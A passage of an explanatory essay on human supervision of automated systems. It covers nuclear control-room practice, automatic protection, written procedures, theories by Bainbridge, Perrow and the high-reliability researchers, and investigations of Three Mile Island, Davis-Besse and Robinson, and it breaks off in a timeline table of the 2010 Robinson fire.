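# Human supervision of highly automated control systems and the reliability of written procedures

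## What operators of automated systems do, and the terms used

In supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes when needed. Nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and chemical plant crews have worked this way for decades, and people who hand tasks to AI systems have begun to do so. A 1983 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quoted in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), described the operator as having already gone from "continuous control element" to supervisor. Nuclear control rooms are a convenient place to start because published rules cover so much of what happens in them.

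### An ordinary shift in a nuclear control room

NRC inspectors learn how a shift works from the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which describes a typical American nuclear plant, though each utility has its own variations. The shift manager is responsible for the whole plant and declares any emergency. Under the shift manager, a unit supervisor gives the orders for one reactor. Two reactor operators work the main panels. One of them, the "operator at the controls", watches the instruments and makes routine adjustments to power, water level and pressure, and may not leave the area until someone else takes over. The other runs tests and does jobs that would distract the first. Outside the control room, non-licensed operators walk the plant, take readings and operate equipment by hand.

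There is also a shift technical advisor, who knows reactor physics and thermodynamics and advises the crew when something goes wrong. The post was created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted. According to the NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a set of training slides, the advisor may be up to ten minutes away from the control room. The manual's example of a single running reactor has twelve people on shift, half of them non-licensed operators. A rule the NRC published in 1983 sets the minimum number of licensed operators.

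A licensed crew is a control room team in which the regulator has examined and licensed the reactor operators and senior operators. The shift manager and unit supervisor hold the senior licence. Operators must pass a requalification examination every year and work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer shifts must spend 40 hours on shift under an active operator before taking the controls again.

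Much of the minute-by-minute control is automatic. In the pressurised water reactors that Westinghouse designed, a control system regulates the water level in the steam generators, as the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes. Pressure has several layers of control. A water spray handles ordinary rises. If a rise is too large for the spray, relief valves open on a signal from the pressure instruments, early enough to keep the reactor from shutting down on high pressure. The safety valves that back them up need no signal and, according to the same manual, must keep the system below 2,750 pounds per square inch, ten per cent over the design value. The operators see all this as readings on a panel. They step in when, for example, a relief valve leaks and someone has to shut the block valve that isolates it.

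Alarms are supposed to alert operators to what the panel readings do not convey. A control room has hundreds of alarm tiles, and when a measurement crosses its limit, a horn sounds and one tile flashes. For an unexpected alarm, the operator silences the horn, tells the supervisor, takes any immediate action, checks that no other alarm came in at the same moment, acknowledges the alarm and then opens the written response for that tile. The response includes checking a second instrument to find out whether the alarm is genuine. After a reactor shutdown, so many alarms may arrive that the crew drops this routine. Operators still acknowledge each alarm, but they announce only those that point to failing safety equipment or worsening conditions, so the sorting depends on their judgement when they are busiest. A faulty alarm that keeps sounding is also a hazard because, according to the NRC manual,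 people naturally assume that the next horn is the same faulty alarm.

### Automatic protection and the first half hour

A protection system backs up the routine controllers and can shut the reactor down. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* divides the Westinghouse version into instruments, logic cabinets, breakers and control rods. When an instrument channel passes its limit, it switches relays in two parallel sets of logic. Each set checks whether enough channels agree and, if they do, opens the breakers. Requiring several channels to agree keeps one broken sensor from shutting down the reactor unnecessarily. The breakers supply the power that holds the rods up, and the NRC explains that the rods fall into the core when the breakers open. The rods are fully in within a few seconds, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy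 Activist Toolkit #11*.

Emergency cooling also starts automatically. According to a design document at the NRC, a single safeguards signal in the AP1000, a later Westinghouse design, trips the reactor and its coolant pumps, sets the valves on two supplies of cooling water and begins to isolate the containment building. In large water-cooled reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the core heats up. Dickerson and colleagues point out that this gives operators time to find out what went wrong.

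In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says a plant's owner should show that the safety systems can cope for about 30 minutes with no operator action. The figure is a design rule, and ONR says it rests on no systematic analysis of the time operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they face a mass of alarms and do not yet understand the situation.

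The rule has an exact form. Let T1 be the moment when the control room learns that a safety system is needed, and Tp the moment by which, on a cautious estimate, the crew has noticed the problem, diagnosed it and planned a response. The safety case may count on the crew from

T2 = the later of (T1 + 30 minutes) and Tp.

The crew must then finish the action (at time Tc) before T3, the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. Suppose a crew would be ready after 12 minutes and needs 8 minutes to act. The designer still assumes that the crew starts at minute 30 and finishes at minute 38, so T3 must be later than minute 38. The 18 minutes between readiness and the assumed start are a margin in case the 12-minute estimate is too low. If diagnosis took 40 minutes, the assumed start would move to minute 40.

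Other official bodies use nearly the same figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. European regulators count the time from the initiating event, and they want any action taken before it has elapsed to have a written procedure that crews regularly practise in a full-scope simulator, a working copy of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant. These rules concern accidents that a plant's design must provide for. ONR does not apply the half-hour rule to more severe accidents, but it tells inspectors to treat claims of early operator action in them with considerable caution, because crews have had little chance to practise.

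Under the ONR guide, operators may still start a safety system early during the half hour, or restart one that has failed, but they should be unable to switch off a working one while the signal that calls for it persists. American operators may shut the reactor down by hand without asking permission whenever its safety is in jeopardy, and may start safety equipment that should have started by itself. Designers avoid relying on operators in the first minutes because operators are least reliable then, but operators are still the backup if the automation fails during that time.

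ONR accepts a faster human response in some jobs. Its example is a crane driver who is already at the controls, faces few possible faults, gets a clear warning and should respond to any fault by stopping.

### Written procedures

Crews follow written procedures for most of what they do by hand. Normal operating procedures cover work such as starting up and changing power. An alarm response procedure covers a particular alarm and gives its limit, possible causes and the actions to take. Abnormal operating procedures cover disturbances less serious than an emergency. Emergency operating procedures give the steps a control room crew follows after a reactor shutdown or a serious fault.

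Emergency procedures can be event-based or symptom-based. With an event-based procedure, the crew must identify the accident before acting. With a symptom-based procedure, the crew responds to measured plant conditions, such as a falling water level, whatever the cause. American plants switched to symptom-based procedures after Three Mile Island.

How people use a written procedure depends on the task. They need the text in front of them at every step of a complex or rarely performed task. For simpler tasks, they can review it beforehand and keep it nearby. They follow administrative rules from memory.

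When a step calls for starting a cooling pump, for example, the supervisor circles the step before reading it aloud, using a code word for the pump's letter ("Bravo" for B). The operator repeats the order, and the supervisor confirms that the repetition is correct. Before touching the switch, the operator stops and thinks through what should happen. A second operator, if one is free, checks that this is the correct step, that the expected response is accurate and that the first operator knows what to do if the pump fails to start. The first operator then turns the switch, reviews the result and reports it in a fixed order: what the instrument measures, the value, the units and the trend. The supervisor draws a slash through the circle. For some steps, another person later independently verifies the equipment's position and signs for it.

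These habits are good at catching slips, such as a misheard number or a hand on the wrong switch, but are less effective against a wrong diagnosis. A crew can read, repeat, check and sign every step of a procedure that does not fit the actual fault. According to the NRC manual, such tools do nothing for safety without a solid understanding of the equipment.

Procedures also do not cover every situation. Equipment may deteriorate without reaching the limit at which any procedure requires action, and operators and engineers then have to write their own plan. In an emergency, senior operators may depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public if no equally protective action that the licence permits is immediately apparent. They must report the departure to the NRC within an hour.

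### What a machine can take over

The word "automated" covers systems as different as a relief valve and an autopilot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Any stage can have a low or high level of automation. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across all four stages. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, rather than only giving advice. The agent in the table has to repair a fault in a program.

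| Stage | Reactor protection system | Autopilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors measure pressure, water level and other conditions | Instruments measure altitude, heading and speed | The agent opens files and runs tests |
| Analysing it | Logic compares readings with fixed limits and counts the channels that agree | A computer compares the flight path with the pilot's settings | The model produces an explanation of the fault |
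| Choosing an action | Designers made the choice in advance: shut down | The computer works out a correction towards the pilot's target | The model selects an edit or a command |
| Carrying it out | Breakers open and the rods fall | Motors move the control surfaces | Software tools make the change, in some set-ups only after a person approves it |

All three systems are highly automated, but the table shows why readers can infer little about the supervisor's job from that label alone. The protection system has one response, which its designers chose years earlier, so a crew can know beforehand exactly what the system should do. The autopilot works towards a target that the pilot chose. The agent can take many different actions, and its supervisor may have to judge a step that nobody foresaw. The same agent is less automated if its settings require it to stop for approval before each command.

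The scheme is useful for sorting systems, but it is less certain that it predicts what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations of real systems.

### Names for what goes wrong

One imaginary case can illustrate most of the terms for how supervision fails. An automatic controller keeps a water tank half full. The tank has sprung a leak, and the controller compensates by opening the supply valve a little further every minute.

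Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the system's present state, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who has it knows that the level is normal but the valve is unusually far open, that there is probably a leak, and that the level will drop once the valve is fully open. Some plants use "situational awareness" more narrowly, for a minute or two spent looking around before starting a job. The out-of-the-loop problem is that operators are worse at detecting faults and taking over manually after automation has been doing the work. In this example, the operator notices the leak late and then handles the valve badly after months of not touching it.

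Complacency means checking automation less often than its real reliability warrants. An operator who rarely checks a very reliable controller is not necessarily complacent, since it may need only rare checks. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an operator might take a silent level alarm as proof that nothing is wrong with the tank. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, a controller might suddenly shut a valve for a reason its operator did not know about.

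The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

### The question and the evidence for it

Accident counts cannot establish how reliably people notice faults in a mostly automated system and step in, or how much procedures, crew size and training help them. One analysis reported in the NRC manual attributed three of every four significant events in the commercial nuclear industry between 1995 and 1999 to human error. That figure leaves out every occasion on which a crew caught a fault in time, so it does not give the rate at which crews succeed or fail.

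Other kinds of evidence fill part of the gap. Theory gives reasons to expect trouble from monitoring and from written rules, but doesn't quantify it. Accident investigations reconstruct in detail what crews saw and did, but they start from cases that went wrong. In controlled experiments, researchers can make the automation fail on purpose and count how many people notice, but the tasks are often simple and the volunteers are often not professionals. Simulator studies test licensed crews on realistic faults, though the crews know they are in a simulator. Field studies observe professionals at their real work. Analysts also estimate the human error probability, which is the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. For AI agents, there are records from actual use, including logs of when people approved or interrupted an action.

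## Theoretical arguments about monitoring and written rules

Much of the theory about supervisory control goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may worsen the problems with human operators that the designer expected to remove. She wrote mainly about chemical and other process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and reasoned largely from what psychologists already knew about skill, memory and attention.

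### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to do without them. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. They also automate only what they know how to automate, leaving operators with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little help in doing them. The remaining tasks have changed since 1983, but they still go to operators. Dickerson and colleagues revisit a well-known 1951 list that credited people with judgement and improvisation and machines with routine and computation, and they observe that machines now rival people at some tasks on the human side.

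The operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that the skill needed to take over fades without use, particularly the feel for how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too much, and sets the process swinging around its target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore perform like a beginner, unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction is making the process swing. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

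Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge doubted that operators retain classroom theory unless they can act on a process and see what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

People who control a process by hand gradually build up predictions and decisions about it in their heads, and this knowledge lasts only for a shift. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes early to get the feel of the plant. Someone who has to take over from automation at once has had no such preparation. Experimenters later tried to measure the resulting loss of awareness directly. ONR's half-hour rule allows for a similar weakness.

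Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies published in 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore have to leave the monitoring to alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators probably won't notice if the system has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

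Operators may get little practice at handling faults. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic controller develops one fault per 10,000 operating hours and an operator works 1,800 hours a year. That operator meets a fault about once every five and a half years (10,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 5.6). If faults arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance of meeting none in the first five years is e^(−0.9), or about 41 per cent. With ten equally likely kinds of fault, the operator meets any particular kind about once in 56 years, which is longer than a career. A plant that runs all year has a fault about every fourteen months, so its managers may think of faults as fairly familiar even though many of the people on shift have never dealt with one.

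The last difficulty is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A computer with fully specified rules can weigh more variables, and faster, than any operator can, so nobody can verify in real time that it is applying the rules correctly. Operators can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement may not be good enough to check the computer either.

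That claim is too strong as it stands, because checkers who perform worse than the machine can still be useful if they notice some of its errors without rejecting too many of its good decisions. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Its operator catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones but also overrules 2 per cent of the right ones, preventing 300 errors and interfering with 19,980 good decisions. This may be worthwhile if overruling the machine means a short pause, but it almost certainly isn't if it means shutting down a power station.

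The half-hour limit may not fully apply to reactor operators, because it comes from people watching a source where hardly anything happens, and operators also adjust power, run tests and answer alarms. Bainbridge accepted that operators get plenty of practice at thinking about their plant if it gives frequent alarms. Her argument applies most strongly to the quietest and most reliable systems.

### The remedies she proposed

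Bainbridge's advice on taking over depends on how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the automation should shut the process down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, designers must provide a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, operators can work out what is happening and shut down manually. For failures in between, they can gain time with responses practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think about them.

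She recommended monitoring with alarms and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms, though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, as with the leaking water tank. It should therefore detect unusual movements as well as missed targets, and its own failures should be obvious. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She advised against staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

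To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. In the illustrative plant above, ten simulated faults a year would give an operator about 55 practice faults for every real one. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She argued that written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and that companies that train operators to follow instructions then rely on the operators' intelligence in situations the instructions do not cover. The most successful automation, which least often needs people to intervene, may therefore need the most spending on operator training. She proposed these ideas for discussion and did not test them in the paper.

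### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Bainbridge attributed operators' difficulties to automation's effects on their skill and attention. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have accidents even with a skilled and attentive crew. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that he came to this view after being asked in 1979 for a paper on Three Mile Island. He set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), which identifies two properties of dangerous systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that no designer planned and that operators cannot see or do not understand in time. Tight coupling means that the process moves fast and cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and there is little slack, so recovery depends mostly on safeguards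 designed in advance.

One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The wreck happened to gash the hull where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew, who may not have realised that oil was burning, sprayed water on the fire, which spread it. Each step is easy to follow afterwards, but nobody on board could have known that a slight jar to the hull had connected a cargo tank to the engine room.

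Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, failures will sooner or later combine in a similar way and spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though he expected them to be rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity and a single cause may disable several at once. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) argued that some systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist.

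A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some hazardous organisations have remarkably few accidents. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, writes that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied several organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the group found that these organisations had deep technical knowledge, stable processes, a high priority on safety and constant attention to small problems. In a crisis, decisions pass to the people on the spot. The Berkeley researchers also valued the redundancy that Perrow distrusted. On a carrier, at least three people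 control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and the most junior sailor may abort a landing.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. The case should favour the Berkeley view, because everyone involved has very strong reasons to prevent an accidental detonation and none has happened. But Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls, and his evidence gave more support to Perrow. In a 1995 summary, *Limits of safety*, he concluded that redundant devices often concealed shared weaknesses, that failures spread quickly from one system to the next, and that parochial interests kept the organisations from learning from near-accidents.

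Leveson and colleagues are less sure, because a close call can show either how lucky an organisation was or how well its defences worked. Perrow describes a false warning of missile attack that could be read both ways. NORAD, the North American air defence command, routinely sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two, and NORAD had no screen to show what it was sending. This is a very good example of the unplanned interactions that Perrow has in mind. Yet satellites and radar showed no launches, and staff established in under three minutes that the warning was false, which is what the Berkeley group would expect of independent checks.

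The accident record is also inconclusive. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, though both have good records, and gave low ratings to manufacturing and mining, where accidents are common. This objection is serious for aircraft, given the number of flights, but weak for nuclear weapons, because sixty years without an accidental detonation cannot rule out an alarming rate. If detonations happened at random once every twenty years on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of sixty years without one (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). A more damaging point is Perrow's admission that he may have inferred some of his ratings from how often the systems had accidents.

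The Berkeley group's evidence has a similar flaw. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they cannot show that the practices they saw produced those records. Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft, and that a carrier in peacetime can usually postpone a landing. The junior sailor's authority also covers only actions that lead to a safe state. Pilots who break off a landing at a busy airport cannot be sure of reaching a safe state, and some have come close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Giving front-line staff the power to stop a process is therefore much safer where stopping creates no new hazard.

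Both camps tend to assume that accidents start with a component failing. The Mars Polar Lander crashed with every part working as specified. Its software mistook a normal signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines, so an operator looking for a faulty component would have found none. Leveson and colleagues prefer that designers remove hazards and loosen coupling rather than add more safety devices, which answers Perrow's claim that safety measures must add complexity. Some new reactor designs take this approach, with fewer moving parts and cooling by natural circulation, but Dickerson and colleagues warn that a valve mistakenly left closed after maintenance could still disable the cooling.

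### Two views of procedures

The dispute over who should decide in a crisis is also about written rules. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two views of them. In the compliance view, experts work out the safest method in advance, operators carry it out, and managers suppress violations. In the adaptation view, rules are one resource among several, and competence is largely the ability to fit them to circumstances.

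Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 report from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, supplied much of the reasoning for adapting procedures to circumstances. She compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, but the traveller has to work out which line on the map is the road ahead. Similarly, a procedure may tell operators to isolate a leaking valve, but they must still recognise the leak, find the valve and judge whether to act now.

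Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, argues that the accident statistics used to support the compliance view leave out the flights that landed safely. He cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. If pilots departed from procedure before 60 per cent of accidents and also on 60 per cent of safe flights, the departures would not help predict accidents. He also describes aircraft mechanics, who may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many defects and get the work done by improvising, and carrier crews, who had almost nothing in writing about how to bring new aircraft into their routines.

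Following a procedure and adapting it can each be unsafe, as Dekker illustrates with the loss of an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast, put off the decision about fuel and worked through the checklists. The fire spread, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. The case does not prove the co-pilot right, because the crew did not know how badly damaged the aircraft was or whether a faster descent would have worked.

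The dilemma can be put as a small calculation, which is not in Dekker's paper but follows his reasoning. Let p be the probability, in the crew's judgement, that the procedure does not fit the situation. Let S be the loss from sticking to a procedure that does not fit, and D the loss from departing from one that does. Departing is the better choice when pS > (1 − p)D, or

p > D / (S + D).

If the two losses are equal, the crew should depart from the procedure once p passes 50 per cent. If fear of punishment makes D seem twice as large, they wait until p passes 67 per cent, and in a fire the extra evidence may come too late. Relaxing the rules lowers the threshold, but then crews abandon more procedures that would have worked. Training can reduce both kinds of mistake if it makes the crew's estimate of p more accurate. Dekker therefore wanted organisations to find out why practice departs from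 procedure and to teach people when and how to adapt, though he conceded that nobody yet knew quite how to teach this.

A water-level gauge might stick in a way that no procedure allows for. Symptom-based procedures do not require the crew to diagnose the fault, but they still rely on the measurements. On the compliance view, the crew should carry out the steps for the level shown, because the people who wrote the procedure had time to think and knew the whole plant, and the margins they built in will probably limit the damage. On the adaptation view, a skilled crew will notice that the reading is inconsistent with the pumps and pressures and will stop relying on it, while a crew trained only to comply will carry on. Supporters of compliance can reply that a less skilled crew may distrust a gauge that is working. Leveson and colleagues point out that operators who ignored procedures have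 prevented some accidents and caused others, and that the information needed to tell the two cases apart usually becomes available afterwards.

American regulation combines the two views by letting senior operators depart from the plant's licence in an emergency but requiring them to report it. Hale and Borys also draw on both in a scheme where organisations keep monitoring and changing their rules.

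### Which claims can be tested

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable cannot be disproved unless it includes a date, because an accident could still follow any quiet period. In 1984 he did give a date, saying he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But Perrow later decided that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because a normal accident requires that everyone was trying hard to be safe. For Fukushima, he could cite the owner's admission that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. However, investigators find poor management after most disasters, and if that disqualifies a case, very few cases will ever count for or against his claim.

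Narrower versions of these claims are open to evidence.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Operators lose manual skill while automation does the work | Long-time monitors take over as smoothly as people who control the process every day |
| People miss rare faults during long periods of watching | Detection stays equally good as faults become rarer and watches longer |
| People cannot usefully check a machine that decides better than they do | Human review improves the combined result, after subtracting the harm from wrong overrides |
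| Very reliable automation needs more operator training | Crews with little training handle rare failures as well as crews with a lot |
| Complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents | Systems rated high on both, by people who have not seen the accident records, do no worse than others with similar hazards |
| High-reliability practices prevent accidents | Organisations that adopt them do no better than similar ones that don't |
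| Compliance is the safest policy even in unforeseen situations | Crews that depart from an ill-fitting procedure regularly do better than crews that follow it |
| Training in adaptation makes crews safer | Crews with such training do no better in unforeseen situations, or lose as much in ordinary ones as they gain |

The claims about skill, attention and checking are the easiest to test, because an experimenter can make a machine fail on purpose. Claims about organisations are harder to test, since major accidents are rare and no two organisations are alike. Testing claims about procedures is further complicated because an experimenter has to think of a fault before staging it. The staged fault can surprise the crew and fall outside their procedures, but it can only stand in for the kind of event Perrow had in mind, which nobody had thought of.

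## Investigations of nuclear plant events: procedures and communication

Real plants develop faults that no experimenter has thought of. In the four American events below, crews faced faults or combinations of faults that their training had not prepared them for. Investigators already knew how each event had ended when they reconstructed it from plant records and interviews.

### Three Mile Island in 1979 and the earlier warning

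At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island. Steam generators carry heat away from a reactor, so the pressure in the reactor system rose. Within about ten seconds, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

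A light on the control panel showed only whether electric power was reaching the mechanism that opened the valve. It went out when the automation commanded the valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. When the light went out, the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps. The crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank on the reactor's piping that normally holds part water and part steam. Because the tank was leaking at the top and steam was forming elsewhere in the system, the pressurizer level rose while the reactor was losing water. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam, pressure surges can damage the system. Within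 five minutes of the start of the accident, the crew had stopped one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the other.

An emergency procedure also listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe beyond the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the temperature reached 285°F. But the crew knew that a valve there had been leaking slightly before the accident, and they were used to high readings. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, so the operators switched them off to prevent damage. About two hours and twenty minutes into the accident, when more people had arrived, the crew closed a block valve behind the relief valve and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

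The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, found that the crew should have left the emergency cooling running instead of cutting it back. It also found that the procedures for this kind of accident were very confusing, and that operators could read them as supporting what the crew did.

A similar event at another plant is better evidence that the fault did not lie with one poor crew. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose there too, and that crew also cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier, because their reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes.

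Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger of operators cutting back the emergency cooling too early. One of them, Bert Dunn, wrote in February 1978 that operators needed clear instructions not to do this, and that at higher power the same mistake could uncover the core. A colleague asked whether the new advice might overfill the system, and nobody settled the question. No such instructions reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident there in March 1979.

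### Davis-Besse, 1985

Davis-Besse had a more serious event on 9 June 1985. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) draws on interviews with the crew that began three days later, so it is unusually detailed about what individual people saw, thought and did.

The reactor was at 90 per cent power. One of the two main feedwater pumps was under manual control because its automatic control had been giving trouble, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985). At 1:35 a.m. the other pump ran too fast and stopped. An operator ran to his panel and sped up the remaining pump, but half a minute later the protection system shut the reactor down because of high pressure.

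For a short time everything went as it had in training. The reactor operators carried out the first actions from memory. The assistant shift supervisor read the same actions aloud from a loose-leaf book about two inches thick, and the operators answered him. An administrative assistant tried to write down the exchange, but they spoke faster than she could write. The shift technical advisor, who was partway through a 24-hour shift, was asleep half a mile from the plant. This was his first reactor shutdown in the job, and he ran to his car to get there.

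The shift supervisor heard the steam safety valves open again. Knowing this was unusual, he searched the panels and found that both main steam isolation valves had closed. No alarm light indicated why. With those valves closed, the remaining feedwater pump was losing the steam that drove it. Steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes without feedwater.

One operator saw the water levels falling and asked permission to start the auxiliary feedwater system before the automation did. He had been trained to act early, and the shift supervisor agreed to the request. No button was labeled for this task, so the operator had to work out which fault signal would start the pumps, then find the right buttons among five identical pairs at knee height on a back panel, while alarms sounded and people called out around him. He pressed the top pair instead of the fourth. This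 signaled that both steam generators had a broken or leaking steam line, and the automation responded as designed by cutting both off from the auxiliary feedwater.

The shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later. The NRC team concluded that the mistake would have had no significant effect on safety if the equipment had then worked. But both auxiliary pumps had stopped because they ran too fast, and two valves failed to reopen. The plant owner's *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* similarly attributes much of the mistake's impact to design deficiencies and failed equipment.

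By now the assistant shift supervisor had reached the step for checking that feedwater was available. There was none, so the procedure directed him to a section on lack of heat transfer. He opened the book at that tab but left it on the desk and went to find out why the valves were shut. By 1:44 a.m. the crew had tried everything they could from the control room.

The rest of the work was elsewhere in the plant. Two equipment operators ran to a pump room three levels below, breaking the company's rule against running. One threw the other the key to the room's padlocked hatch. Two more opened the stuck valves by hand in about three and a half minutes. The assistant shift supervisor went to start an electric pump that needed no steam. The plant had taken this pump out of service in January by closing four valves and removing its fuses.

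The reactor's cooling water was heating up by about 4°F a minute, and the emergency procedure called for the crew to pump water straight into the reactor system and let it out through the relief valve, which would carry heat away without the steam generators. This would also have spilled radioactive water inside the containment building and kept the plant shut for a long clean-up. The shift supervisor put it off because he expected to have feedwater back very soon.

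He was right. The equipment operators started the auxiliary pumps, water reached the steam generators, and the crew brought the plant to a stable shutdown with no major damage or abnormal release. The relief valve also malfunctioned. According to the NRC's *Issue 125 Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event*, it opened three times and was slow to close the third time, which let the pressure fall rapidly. An operator closed the block valve, a step the crew at Three Mile Island had taken only after more than two hours.

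The good outcome does not prove that the delay was wise. The shift supervisor was relying on a system that had just failed in several ways, and the NRC team counted seven malfunctions and errors at the plant in the first seven minutes. If the pumps had failed again, he would have started the drastic cooling later, with a hotter reactor. But he knew that four people were already working on the pumps and valves, which the procedure's writers could not have known.

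### Robinson, 2010

On 28 March 2010, a cable caught fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. The times in the table below come from the NRC's inspection report, *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010). The charging pumps top up the reactor's cooling water and also cool the seals of the main coolant pumps.

| Time | What happened in the plant | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:52 | A cable fault starts a fire and the reactor shuts down. Valves without power fail open and let steam escape to the condenser, which cools the reactor system. Another valve closes and cuts off one source of seal cooling | Opens the emergency procedure |
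| 18:56 | Steam continues to escape | One operator starts the fire procedure, which occupies him for about 30 minutes |
| 18:58 | The pressurizer level falls below the bottom of its scale | Does not recognise how fast the level is falling |
| 19:00 | Low pressure starts emergency injection. The charging pumps' tank runs low and fails to switch over to a larger one | Regards the injection as normal and misses the failed switch |
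| 19:25 | An instrument circuit loses power, which happens to close the main steam isolation valves and stop the cooling | Had not closed these valves |
| 19:31 | Seal cooling returns | Finds the closed valve after 39 minutes and reopens it |
| 19:37 | The charging pumps' tank is empty and their flow stops | Realises nine minutes later that the tank never switched over |
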